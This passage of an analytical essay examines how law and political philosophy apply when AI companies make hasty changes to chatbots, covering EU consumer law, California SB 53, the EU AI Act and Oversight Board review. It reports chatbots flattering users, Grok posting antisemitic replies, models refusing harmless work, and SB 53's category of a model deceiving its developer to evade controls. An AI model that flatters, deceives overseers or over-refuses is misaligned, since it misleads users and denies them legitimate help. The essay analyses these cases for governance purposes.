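The order applied "until further notice", but the department could revoke it at any time and did so within eighteen days. The department gave the public no reasons and reviewed its own decision. Members of Congress could ask questions but had no quick way to change the outcome.

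Once the letter arrived, Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 worldwide, because it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners in the United States. Over the following weeks, Anthropic could have let American users prove their status with identity documents, but it would have had to collect sensitive records for a restriction that might end any day. Anthropic also told users promptly. Willison had already quoted its statement by 9:01 p.m., when he noted that he still had access, almost an hour before access ended.

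If the government was right about the danger, the classifier was a proportionate, targeted repair and a far smaller one than the suspension. But if Anthropic was right, the classifier restricted harmless work mainly to satisfy officials. Anthropic later loosened it, and the company's disclosure was good except that it left out the false-alarm rate. CAISI tested the safeguards, and the Commerce Department could have withheld its approval.

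That reviewer focused on whether Fable 5 blocked enough, and nobody had a similar duty to check for excessive blocking. Anthropic could have asked some of the open letter's signers to try the classifier on their daily work before July 1. Excessive blocking also harms security. According to the five senators, the company that OpenAI's models attacked in July had to investigate the breach with a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the work.

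## What the law requires when a company changes a service in a hurry

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 to comply with a government order. Most of the other companies chose their own fixes but still had legal duties. In the European Union, consumer law sets conditions for changing a digital service that people already use. California and the EU also require developers of the most powerful AI models to report some dangerous incidents. None of these rules requires a company to ask its users before changing a chatbot.

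### The right to leave after a change

Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, known as the Digital Content Directive, governs changes to services that a company supplies over a period of time. EU countries had to write the directive into national law and apply it from January 2022. The rules on changes cover only contracts made after that date. Every ChatGPT account meets this condition, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

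Under Article 19, the contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. The change must cost the consumer nothing extra, and the company must explain it clearly. If the change harms the consumer's access to the service or use of it in more than a minor way, the consumer can cancel free of charge. In that case, the company must also give notice "reasonably in advance", in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email.

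OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o on August 7, 2025 shows how these conditions might apply, although a court could read several of them differently. Someone in Lyon who paid for ChatGPT Plus and used it privately was clearly a consumer. The directive also protects people who provide personal data instead of paying, unless the company uses the data only to run the service or meet legal requirements. A free user who let OpenAI train models on her conversations would therefore have a stronger claim than one who had opted out. The #Keep4o campaigner who called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business might have no claim, because consumers are people acting outside their trade or profession. EU countries can extend the protection to others.

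The conditions in Article 19 don't apply to repairs that keep a service in conformity, meaning it matches the contract and the normal standard for services of its type. If flattery had put ChatGPT below that standard for a general assistant, the April 2025 rollback was a repair of this kind, and OpenAI owed no advance notice under Article 19. But OpenAI did not present its August removal of GPT-4o as a repair.

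Article 19 also doesn't cover new contracts, for instance when a company distributes a new version. OpenAI could argue that GPT-5 is a new version, but this looks weak because subscribers kept their existing contracts.

OpenAI's contract also had to contain a valid reason for the removal. The recitals, which explain the European Union directive in its opening pages, give examples of valid reasons, such as adapting to new technology or coping with more users. Simplifying a confusing menu might count as an operational reason, but only if the contract provided for it. A clause that let the company change anything at any time would not give a reason for the removal.

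The price of Plus stayed the same, so OpenAI met the condition on cost. It listed the models it was removing in its release notes, but it is doubtful that posting a web page counts as informing each consumer.

The outcome would probably depend on whether losing GPT-4o did subscribers more than minor harm. A court would have to judge this objectively, by the quality, functions and other main features normal for services of that type. A subscriber's grief would carry little weight on its own. OpenAI could argue that GPT-5 did the same jobs, often better. A subscriber could answer that the paid plan included a choice of models and that OpenAI had withdrawn eight in one day. That claim is reasonable, but a complaint about tone alone would be hard to win against the maker of a general assistant. Replika's subscribers in EU countries other than Italy had a better case in February 2023, because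 Luka had sold them a romantic partner and intimacy was a main feature of the product.

If the harm was more than minor, OpenAI broke the rule on notice by announcing and removing the model on the same day. It should have written to subscribers beforehand to tell them the date, what would change and that they had a right to cancel. Article 19 doesn't specify how many days' notice is required or make a separate exception for emergencies, so a company with an urgent fix would have to argue that very short notice was reasonable or that the fix was a repair.

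Subscribers could then have canceled within 30 days of the change or of being informed, whichever came later, and recovered the unused part of their fee. Someone with 20 days left of a 30-day, $20 plan would get back about $13, and a Replika subscriber with nine months left of a $69.99 annual plan would get back about $52. If the change also left the service below the required standard, the consumer could demand that the company fix it or reduce the price. Few people would sue over $13, so enforcement would depend largely on consumer organizations, which can bring cases to a court or an authority.

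OpenAI probably ended most of these claims by giving paying users GPT-4o back by August 12. Consumers lose the right to cancel if the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the required standard. Free users, however, could get GPT-4o only by subscribing, which is an extra cost. Article 19 also does not address the days when nobody could rely on having it. The routing OpenAI tested in September further weakens its position, because subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o no longer got it for every message.

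The right to cancel is a poor remedy for people attached to a chatbot, because they wanted to keep using it. But Article 19 gives a company a financial reason to warn them or keep the old version available.

### California's rules on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

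A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can make the change before explaining it. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification", which leaves the company some room to decide that a change is too small to need a justification.

This duty covers the safety framework but not documents about a model's values or manner, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. If California's rule had covered the Spec, and OpenAI had considered its October 2026 change to the principle on side effects to be material, the company would have had to publish a justification by November 28.

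Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A prompt edit probably would not count as substantial, even one as disruptive as the unauthorized edit that made Grok talk about "white genocide" in May 2025.

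A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
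- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

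These definitions exclude most of the harm in the cases from 2023 to 2026. If a flattering model contributed to 60 suicides in a month, the deaths would follow from 60 separate conversations, not a single incident, and flattery is not among the three kinds of conduct. The family of someone who died might argue that the developer had lost control of the model, a phrase the law does not define, but that would stretch its ordinary meaning. The bypass that Amazon reported in Fable 5 would probably not qualify either, since nobody claimed it had injured anyone. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved no reported deaths, so it would most plausibly fit the category on deception.

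SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. It has no such rule for descriptions of a chatbot's manner, such as OpenAI's reference to "subtle changes" in April 2025, though general laws against deceiving consumers might apply.

Users are unlikely to learn much from the incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but the summary will combine the reports and omit identifying details. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for them.

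### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers smaller harms. Under Article 55, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Models with systemic risk are very capable ones whose faults could do widespread damage. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later.

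A separate set of duties covers systems the act classes as high-risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* warns that the Commission's draft guidance on incidents applies only to those systems, so a chatbot developer can't rely on it to interpret Article 55.

Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The longest deadline is 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

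These reports must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action. OpenAI's public postmortem of May 2025 included much of this information, though the Code requires companies to report only to the authorities. Signatories must also watch the media and research for reports of incidents, and give users a clear way to report them.

A developer facing lawsuits may worry that a report will become evidence against it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and stated that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the facts in a report could still help someone suing the developer.

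In the EU, serious harm to one person's health can trigger a report, and so can a violation of fundamental rights. If a chatbot reinforced a man's delusions and he ended up in hospital, its developer might have to report this there but not in California. Grok's undressing of people in photographs could be reportable as a violation of fundamental rights if the model behind it was one with systemic risk.

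The AI Office learns about a fix after the company has chosen it. But the Commission can demand information, seek access to a model or recall it, so it has more power over a developer than the clinicians who advised OpenAI had. The main limitation of the reporting duty is that it covers only serious harm, so a developer that makes a chatbot colder or changes its politics has no incident to report unless the change itself seriously harms someone.

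### Acting first and answering later

In other fields, lawmakers have written rules for people who can't wait for the normal procedure. Besides the emergency constitution in Evelyn Douek's comparison, such rules exist for US government agencies, drug companies and online marketplaces.

| | US agency rules | US drug labels | EU marketplace terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Advance comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest | New information about a drug's safety | A legal duty that leaves no time, or an unforeseen and imminent danger such as fraud or malware |
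| Permitted act | Issue a binding rule without proposing it first | Add or strengthen a warning before approval | Change the terms without the usual 15-day wait |
| Deadline | Publish the reasons with the rule; no general deadline for reviewing later comments | Get the application to the regulator before using the new label | Notify the businesses affected; no fixed date for a later review |
| Reviewer | The courts, and the agency itself if it invites comments | The Food and Drug Administration | The marketplace's complaints staff, mediators and the courts |

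Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before making it final. It can skip this step if it has "good cause", the trigger in the table. Agencies that skip it often issue an interim final rule, which takes effect while they collect comments and decide whether to change it. The act sets no expiry date for such a rule, so it can stay in place for years if the agency never addresses the comments.

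In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies had skipped the proposal stage for about 35% of major rules published from 2003 to 2010. In a sample of 123 such rules, agencies had asked for comments afterwards on 77, but had not responded to the comments on 26 of those 77. When they did respond, they often improved the rule. Comments after the fact can therefore be useful, but asking for them is a weak safeguard if there is no deadline for responding.

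A developer could easily copy the procedure. When OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt on a Sunday night in April 2025, it could have published the new line with a short explanation and taken comments from Monday. But if a federal agency rushes out a rule without good cause, people affected by the rule can ask a court to strike it down. ChatGPT's users can't challenge a rushed change this way, because OpenAI had no legal duty to consult them.

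Drug companies usually need the Food and Drug Administration's approval before they make an important change to a label. But a company that learns of a new danger can add or strengthen a warning as soon as the agency has received its application. The agency reviews the change afterwards and can reject it. A company that wants to weaken a warning has to wait for approval.

This freedom to act early also makes delay harder to excuse. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, a woman who had lost part of her arm after an injection sued the drug's maker over an inadequate warning. The company argued that federal approval of the label protected it. The US Supreme Court disagreed in 2009, partly because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the regulator's approval. By the same reasoning, xAI could not have blamed a review procedure for the hours its staff took on July 8, 2025 to stop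 Grok's replies after noticing its antisemitic posts.

A similar rule for chatbots would let developers tighten a safeguard immediately but make them wait before loosening one. Under such a rule, xAI could have deleted Grok's retired instructions that day, but it would have needed approval before giving Grok permission to be politically incorrect.

The cautious change is often harder to identify for a chatbot than for a drug label. A stronger warning leaves the drug unchanged, while a stricter filter changes the product. Luka hurt many subscribers by tightening Replika's limits, and refusing to talk to a suicidal person can be riskier than continuing. The drug regulator also starts with clinical trial evidence and a label it has already approved. No agency has approved ChatGPT's normal behavior, so a reviewer would have no comparable baseline for judging a change.

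The EU's platform-to-business regulation, which the EU's legal database EUR-Lex lists as in force, protects businesses that sell to consumers through online marketplaces and similar services. A marketplace changing its terms must give these businesses at least 15 days' notice, and longer if they need more time to adapt. A change made without proper notice is void, which is a stronger sanction than anything in Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive. In an emergency the marketplace can skip the waiting period, but it still has to notify the businesses.

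Marketplaces, except small ones, must also run a free complaints system and give each complainant an individual answer in plain language. They must publish the number and main types of complaints, how long they took to handle them, and the outcomes. A marketplace can keep its decision in force while it considers a complaint. A chatbot developer could do the same after an urgent fix by leaving the safeguard on, answering people who believe it has harmed them, and publishing how often it reversed a decision.

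The emergency exception would need rewriting to cover chatbots. The export-control order against Fable 5 resembles the legal duty that the exception describes, and a serious jailbreak might count as a cybersecurity risk. But its list of dangers does not include a model that encourages delusions or urges a user to keep fasting. The regulation is also limited to contract terms and to businesses that sell to consumers, so it gives no rights to someone who talks to ChatGPT at home.

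Even this protection may shrink, because a proposed package to simplify digital laws would repeal the regulation, as Göhsl (2026) explains in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*. He warns that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, relies on the regulation for definitions, so legislators would have to renegotiate that act first. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that national governments had agreed their position on the package. They would repeal only parts of the regulation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, and negotiations on the final text could not begin until the European Parliament had adopted its own position.

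## Arguments over which fast fixes are justified and what must follow them

The law leaves most fast fixes to companies' discretion, so whether a company was right to act alone is largely a moral question. Philosophers have long debated the similar question of what gives a government the right to decide for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) surveys their answers. Some base that right on the results of a decision, some on how it was made, and some on both.

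Other writers, including Gilad Abiri (2026) in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, study whether people believe that power is legitimate. Abiri argues that people may reject a system that works well if they can't see who wrote its rules or how to challenge them. A company that wants to keep its customers should care about this, but people's belief that a fix was legitimate is a poor test of whether it was right. Abiri cites research in China in which respondents saw policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate when they had a basis in formal law. A company could likewise win trust with an official-looking notice that leaves out what users most need to know.

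### Judging a fix by its results

Instrumentalists are philosophers who judge power by its results. Jeremy Bentham, for example, held that a law is legitimate if it contributes to citizens' happiness. Two recent instrumentalists, Richard Arneson and Steven Wall, would accept less political equality if that brought people closer to equality overall. Instrumentalists value consultation only when it leads to better decisions.

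Joseph Raz's account of authority is the easiest to apply to chatbots because it starts from the individual. He thinks one person has authority over another if following the first person's directions would help the second better do what they already have reason to do. A man who has stopped sleeping and believes that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts has reason to rest and see a doctor. If a reasoning model is more likely than GPT-4o to help him do so, Raz's test supports OpenAI's decision to switch models without asking. The test gives much less support to switching models on a widow who wants to talk about her husband, because OpenAI isn't obviously better than she is at judging which conversation helps.

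*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that agreement doesn't prove a rule is right, because majorities have often endorsed discriminatory rules. The paper supports public deliberation about AI but warns that a model trained on "aggregate preference" follows the preferences of whichever people the developer paid for ratings.

John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron objected that adding up benefits convinces only the people who gain. Luka could have told its paying subscribers that removing erotic roleplay protected children, but they would still have borne the loss while others benefited. Who measures the results also matters, since OpenAI itself supplied most of the evidence that its newer models handled crises better.

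### Giving people a say or a way to object

Pure proceduralists believe that a fair democratic procedure makes its result legitimate, whatever the result is. They argue that people disagree too deeply about good outcomes to use them as a shared standard. This is persuasive about Grok's politics, since Musk's supporters and critics would never agree on how politically incorrect a chatbot should be, but less so about replies that praised Hitler. David Estlund pointed out that tossing a coin is fair too. If xAI had tossed a coin over whether to delete the instructions behind those replies, nobody would have had good reason to accept a decision to keep them.

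Other philosophers object to being under someone else's power, however well that person uses it. Philip Pettit thinks a state can impose a just order and still be illegitimate because of how it imposed it. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that even power used wisely and for good ends threatens people's equality and their ability to govern themselves, unless whoever holds it has proper authority. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he asks on what basis AI companies could think they have democratic authority to build such disruptive technology at all. Abiri's earlier *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) raises the same problem about the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude, and proposes that the public write such principles instead.

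If Lazar is right, a developer that lacks the authority to make a Sunday-night fix also lacked the authority to launch the system. Leaving the fault in place would not make the developer more legitimate. His argument is therefore a better reason to change who governs AI companies than to forbid a particular fix.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel proposed looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, instead of trying to identify the true ones. Some later writers hope that people can at least agree on a process. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), any real process is unlikely to be completely legitimate, because some people will always have more power, expertise and information than others. If so, a fix can't be ruled out just because the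 process behind it was imperfect.

Procedure also includes what happens after a decision, so a company that had no time to consult anyone before a fix can still let people challenge it afterwards. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) describes conditions that apply before, during and after the use of power, such as notice, a chance to comment, consistency and ways to contest the outcome. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes advice, which a company can ignore, from processes that bind it.

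### When urgency lowers the standard

Ross Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, distinguishes "foundational" legitimacy, which requires a government to keep its citizens safe, from "contingent" legitimacy, which requires it to use power in ways they can accept. In much of the world, the second now means respecting democracy and individual rights. The two are usually compatible, but Mittiga argues that safety comes first when they conflict. His examples include the limits on movement and assembly during the COVID-19 pandemic. He intends the argument as a warning to prevent emergencies that only such restrictions could resolve.

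On the view that a company may skip consultation to protect people, xAI could silence Grok on July 8, 2025, and OpenAI could route messages about suicide to another model. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o that August would not be justified, because the company didn't claim to be protecting anyone.

*Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Mittiga's book, doubts that the two parts can be kept separate, because every society lives with some danger and its citizens have to judge how much is acceptable. The same problem arises with chatbots. A service with hundreds of millions of users will always have some in crisis, so its developer could claim a permanent emergency. Jonathan White, in *Emergency Europe*, warns that in European politics the language of emergency can leave "decisions of lasting consequence shielded from public debate".

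Companies also differ from governments, which have a duty to protect their citizens and usually answer to voters. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane devised a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which no electorate chooses directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a body must not contribute to grave injustice, must have no obvious alternative that would do better, and must follow its own rules. Applying the last condition to a company requires no theory of democracy. OpenAI failed to meet it by leaving some model updates out of its release notes after promising to announce every one.

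The cases best fit a mixed view, provided that urgency lowers the standard only while the urgency lasts. The lower standard applies to OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt edit in April 2025, but not to the choice of which version to keep for the months that followed.

### Is going back easier to justify?

A company that restores an earlier version knows more about what it is releasing than one that writes a new fix, because people have already used that version and many of its faults have had time to appear. Restoring it also stops the company from using an emergency to introduce something new. xAI was reversing an accident when it deleted Grok's retired instructions in July 2025, but it made a political choice four days later when it added an instruction permitting Grok to be politically incorrect.

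But the company probably never consulted anyone about the earlier version either. Continuing to use it could count as accepting it, much as John Locke thought citizens could tacitly consent to a government, but only if users knew what they were accepting. OpenAI had not told users in early April 2025 that the March version of GPT-4o, which it later restored, was itself unusually flattering.

The company also has to decide how far back to go. When OpenAI rolled back its update, it was partly deciding that the March version's technical gains were worth some extra flattery. An earlier version may be only days old. xAI's new permission resembled a line it had removed three days before, so if any return to earlier wording needed less justification, xAI could have presented the new line as a restoration.

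Companies should have some leeway to restore an earlier version without consultation because its risks are better known than those of a new one, not because anyone agreed to it. The leeway should be temporary, and greatest when the earlier version was in public use for months without serious complaint. A company that restores an old version overnight can publish that version's known faults the next day and then ask users whether to keep it.

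### Google's pause of Gemini's images of people

Switching a feature off can seem neutral, because the company treats everyone alike and doesn't replace one contested value with another. Google, for example, stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating any images of people on February 22, 2024, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. It had added image generation three weeks earlier. People were sharing historically inaccurate pictures in which Gemini gave figures various ethnicities and often left out White people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

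The next day, Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) described two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned but gave no date. Google began restoring it about six months later, in late August 2024, starting with paying customers.

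The pause was usefully neutral, because while Gemini drew no people, Google did not have to decide how varied a picture of "a football player" should be. But it affected users unevenly. A teacher making a worksheet about jobs lost a tool that may have worked well for her, while someone who wanted landscapes was unaffected. The loss was still modest because the feature was only three weeks old. When Luka switched off a feature, some of its subscribers had built relationships around it for years.

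Google also had to make the disputed choice before it could turn the feature back on. Raghavan had already outlined a rule under which general requests would produce a range of people and specific requests would produce accurate images. The rule is sensible, though people could disagree about which requests are specific. Google had six months to consult people about this, but Raghavan mentioned testing and not consultation.

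For the necessity test, the relevant harm was mostly offense and false history, with no sign of imminent danger. The pause stopped both, and Google could easily reverse it. A narrower block on historical scenes might have stopped the worst pictures, but it would not have fixed the unnecessary refusals. Google explained itself within a day, but it set no end date for the pause, and no outsider had the power to review it. The pause was justified as a temporary measure for a new feature, but it became harder to defend as months passed and outsiders still had no say in what would replace it.

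### Emergencies of a company's own making

It seems unfair for a company to skip consultation before a hasty launch and then skip it again because the launch went wrong. OpenAI launched its flattering update despite testers' doubts, and X gave the public a button for editing photographs of strangers without the safeguards it later had to add. The duty to prevent emergencies that Mittiga describes supports the charge of unfairness, since a company that neglects this duty has less excuse for the powers it uses later.

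Fast fixes can also give companies an incentive to skip consultation before launch. Suppose two companies build the same image editor. One spends three weeks consulting child-protection groups before release, while the other releases it immediately and repairs it after a scandal. If nobody holds the hasty launch against the second company, it gains three weeks on its rival and never has to consult anyone.

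But refusing to let the second company act would punish its victims. A woman whose photograph strangers are undressing needs the feature switched off today, whoever is to blame. The company still has to make the fix, and making it does not excuse the original fault. That fault is a reason to expect more of the company afterwards, including a fuller explanation, help for the people it harmed, and a review that covers the launch as well as the fix.

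A review that covers only the repair can easily miss the most important decision. The evidence in OpenAI's postmortem suggests that the company's worst decision in April 2025 was to release the update, and that both repairs were better than leaving it in place. A review of the rollback alone would have been fairly favorable to OpenAI.

### Asking people who liked the harmful version

In OpenAI's A/B test, users had preferred the flattering model. A vote among them might have kept it.

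The Condorcet jury theorem, a result in probability, shows how serious this could be. Suppose 1,001 people vote independently on which of two versions is better for them. If each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if praise misleads people slightly, so that each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong more than 99.9% of the time, and asking more people would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

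Real users influence one another, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the theorem still shows why the choice of question matters. If people were right 45% of the time about replies to their own messages and 55% of the time about a general rule, the same crowd would almost certainly be wrong about the replies and right about the rule.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) treats people's preferences as evidence about how an AI system should behave, but not as the final standard. A company can therefore consult users without promising to do what most of them want. It can tell them about the risks, ask clinicians and the families of people who were harmed, and explain why it rejected a popular option. Drawing on James Fishkin's research on public deliberation, Abiri suggests that people can become more willing to accept hard trade-offs when they are given time and information.

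Cristina Lafont adds a reason that doesn't depend on users being right. She objects to treating citizens merely as sources of information for finding the correct answer, because decisions must also be justified to them. On this view, a subscriber who prefers flattery is owed an explanation even if she is wrong about what is good for her.

The worry about users' judgment also counts against leaving the decision to the company. OpenAI trusted the same ratings when it released the update, so it was as prone to the error as its users were. The worry is a good argument against settling safety questions by quick preference votes, but a weak one against consultation.

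### What the Oversight Board did about Donald Trump

When a fix cannot wait for consultation, a later review might take its place. The best-documented test of this comes from social media, where Facebook (now Meta) had set up an Oversight Board of outside members that could make binding decisions on its moderation of posts and accounts.

On January 6, 2021, while rioters were inside the US Capitol, President Donald Trump posted a video and a statement that praised them. Facebook removed both and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block "indefinitely", with a minimum of two weeks. On January 21 it asked the Oversight Board whether this was right.

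The Oversight Board's *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021), published that May, upheld Facebook's January 6 and 7 restrictions on Trump. His posts had severely broken Facebook's rules, violence was under way, and he had 35 million followers on Facebook alone. But the Board found the indefinite penalty unacceptable, because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty and the company had given no criteria for ending it. The Board accepted that a company needs some discretion in urgent situations, but wrote that it cannot leave users in uncertainty indefinitely.

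The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate penalty consistent with its own rules. It refused to choose one itself and accused the company of trying to avoid its responsibilities. In June 2021 Facebook replaced the indefinite suspension with a two-year suspension, counted from January 7, and said it would assess the risk to public safety before lifting it. Meta let Trump back in early 2023.

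Because the Board had binding power, an open-ended ban became one with a set length and a test for ending it. The decision also supports the mixed view of legitimacy, since the emergency justified acting at once but not leaving the ban open-ended.

The review also had serious gaps. It took about four months, and Facebook had sent the Board the case and framed the question. The Board asked whether the platform's design had amplified Trump's posts and whether Facebook had studied this. Facebook declined to answer, which made it hard for the Board to tell whether earlier, milder steps would have been enough. The Board recommended that Facebook examine its own contribution to the events, but the Board's recommendations, unlike its decisions on cases, do not bind the company. Abiri cites Evelyn Douek's criticism that the Board's reliance on Meta limits its independence, its access to data and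 its influence on what happens next. He adds that such a body can improve how a company uses its power but cannot justify the company having so much of it.

### Whether a later review can replace consultation

A review that cannot change anything gives people no real say. Governments have had the same problem with emergency powers. *Permanent Emergency*, an essay on France and Israel, argues that democracies often assume they will return to normal without creating any way to force that return, so "temporariness begins to operate more as a promise than a constraint". xAI made a similar promise when it instructed Grok 4 not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs, because it called for a proper fix to the model but set no date for one.

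Advice can improve a decision even when the decision-maker is free to ignore it. US agencies often improved their interim final rules after reading comments, although they didn't have to adopt any of the suggestions. A developer should therefore welcome advisory reviews but should not present them as a substitute for consultation.

Reversing a change after a review does not undo all its effects. Reinstating a companion app's old character after three months cannot give users back those months, and no reversal can undo a death that a better-chosen fix would have prevented. By then the company may also have retrained its model around the new behavior, which makes going back expensive. A later review can adequately replace prior consultation only if it happens quickly, while the earlier version still exists and few people depend on the new one. A company that has weeks before a change takes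 effect, as OpenAI did before it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, can consult people beforehand instead.

### Proposals for reviewing changes

Abiri and the Oversight Board have made the most concrete proposals. The Board wrote about social media and Abiri about AI systems generally, so the examples below apply their ideas to particular fixes.

| Proposal | Author | What it would have meant in one case | Main weakness |
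|---|---|---|---|
| A dated change log, advance notice of important changes, and a short statement of reasons | Abiri | xAI explains Grok's new political instruction separately from the repair | The company may decide what counts as important |
| Petitions to change a rule, with a duty to respond | Abiri | OpenAI answers subscribers who want to see when it has switched models | The answer can be no |
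| An internal appeal, then an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator | Abiri | A Replika subscriber challenges the loss of a paid feature | Thousands may appeal at once |
| A published crisis policy with a fixed time for review | Oversight Board | Google sets a date to reconsider Gemini's pause | The company can keep renewing the measure |
| Basic rules that a public body adopts and amends | Abiri | A public body decides whether companion apps may offer adults sexual content | Too slow for the emergency itself |

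Abiri adds measures to make appeals harder to ignore. Companies should publish short deadlines, and a missed deadline should not count as a refusal. Reviewers need guaranteed access to records, including material about the model when a single conversation cannot explain what happened. A public register would list appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. He also warns that companies can win trust with committees and procedures that change nothing in practice.

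Individual appeals suit account suspensions better than changes to a chatbot. Facebook could let one person back without affecting anyone else's account, but OpenAI could not restore April's flattering version of GPT-4o to everyone who asked for it without exposing some of them to harm. A reviewer of a chatbot change should examine the fix as a whole, using a sample of complaints and the company's own test results. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) considers who sets a system's objectives as well as the outcome and the procedure, and a review could do the same. A reviewer of the GPT-4o rollback could then have questioned OpenAI's reliance on users' ratings and return visits.

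The proposals leave open what should happen if a company misses a review date. British emergency regulations lapse, which puts pressure on ministers to act. But if OpenAI's prompt edit of April 2025 had lapsed before the rollback, the flattery would have returned. When a fix guards against serious harm, it would be better to keep it running and pass the decision to the outside reviewer. Automatic expiry is a better rule when the fix takes something valuable from people who face little danger themselves. If Luka's ban on erotic roleplay had expired after 30 days for adults who had proved their age, the company would have had to give them a reason for renewing it.
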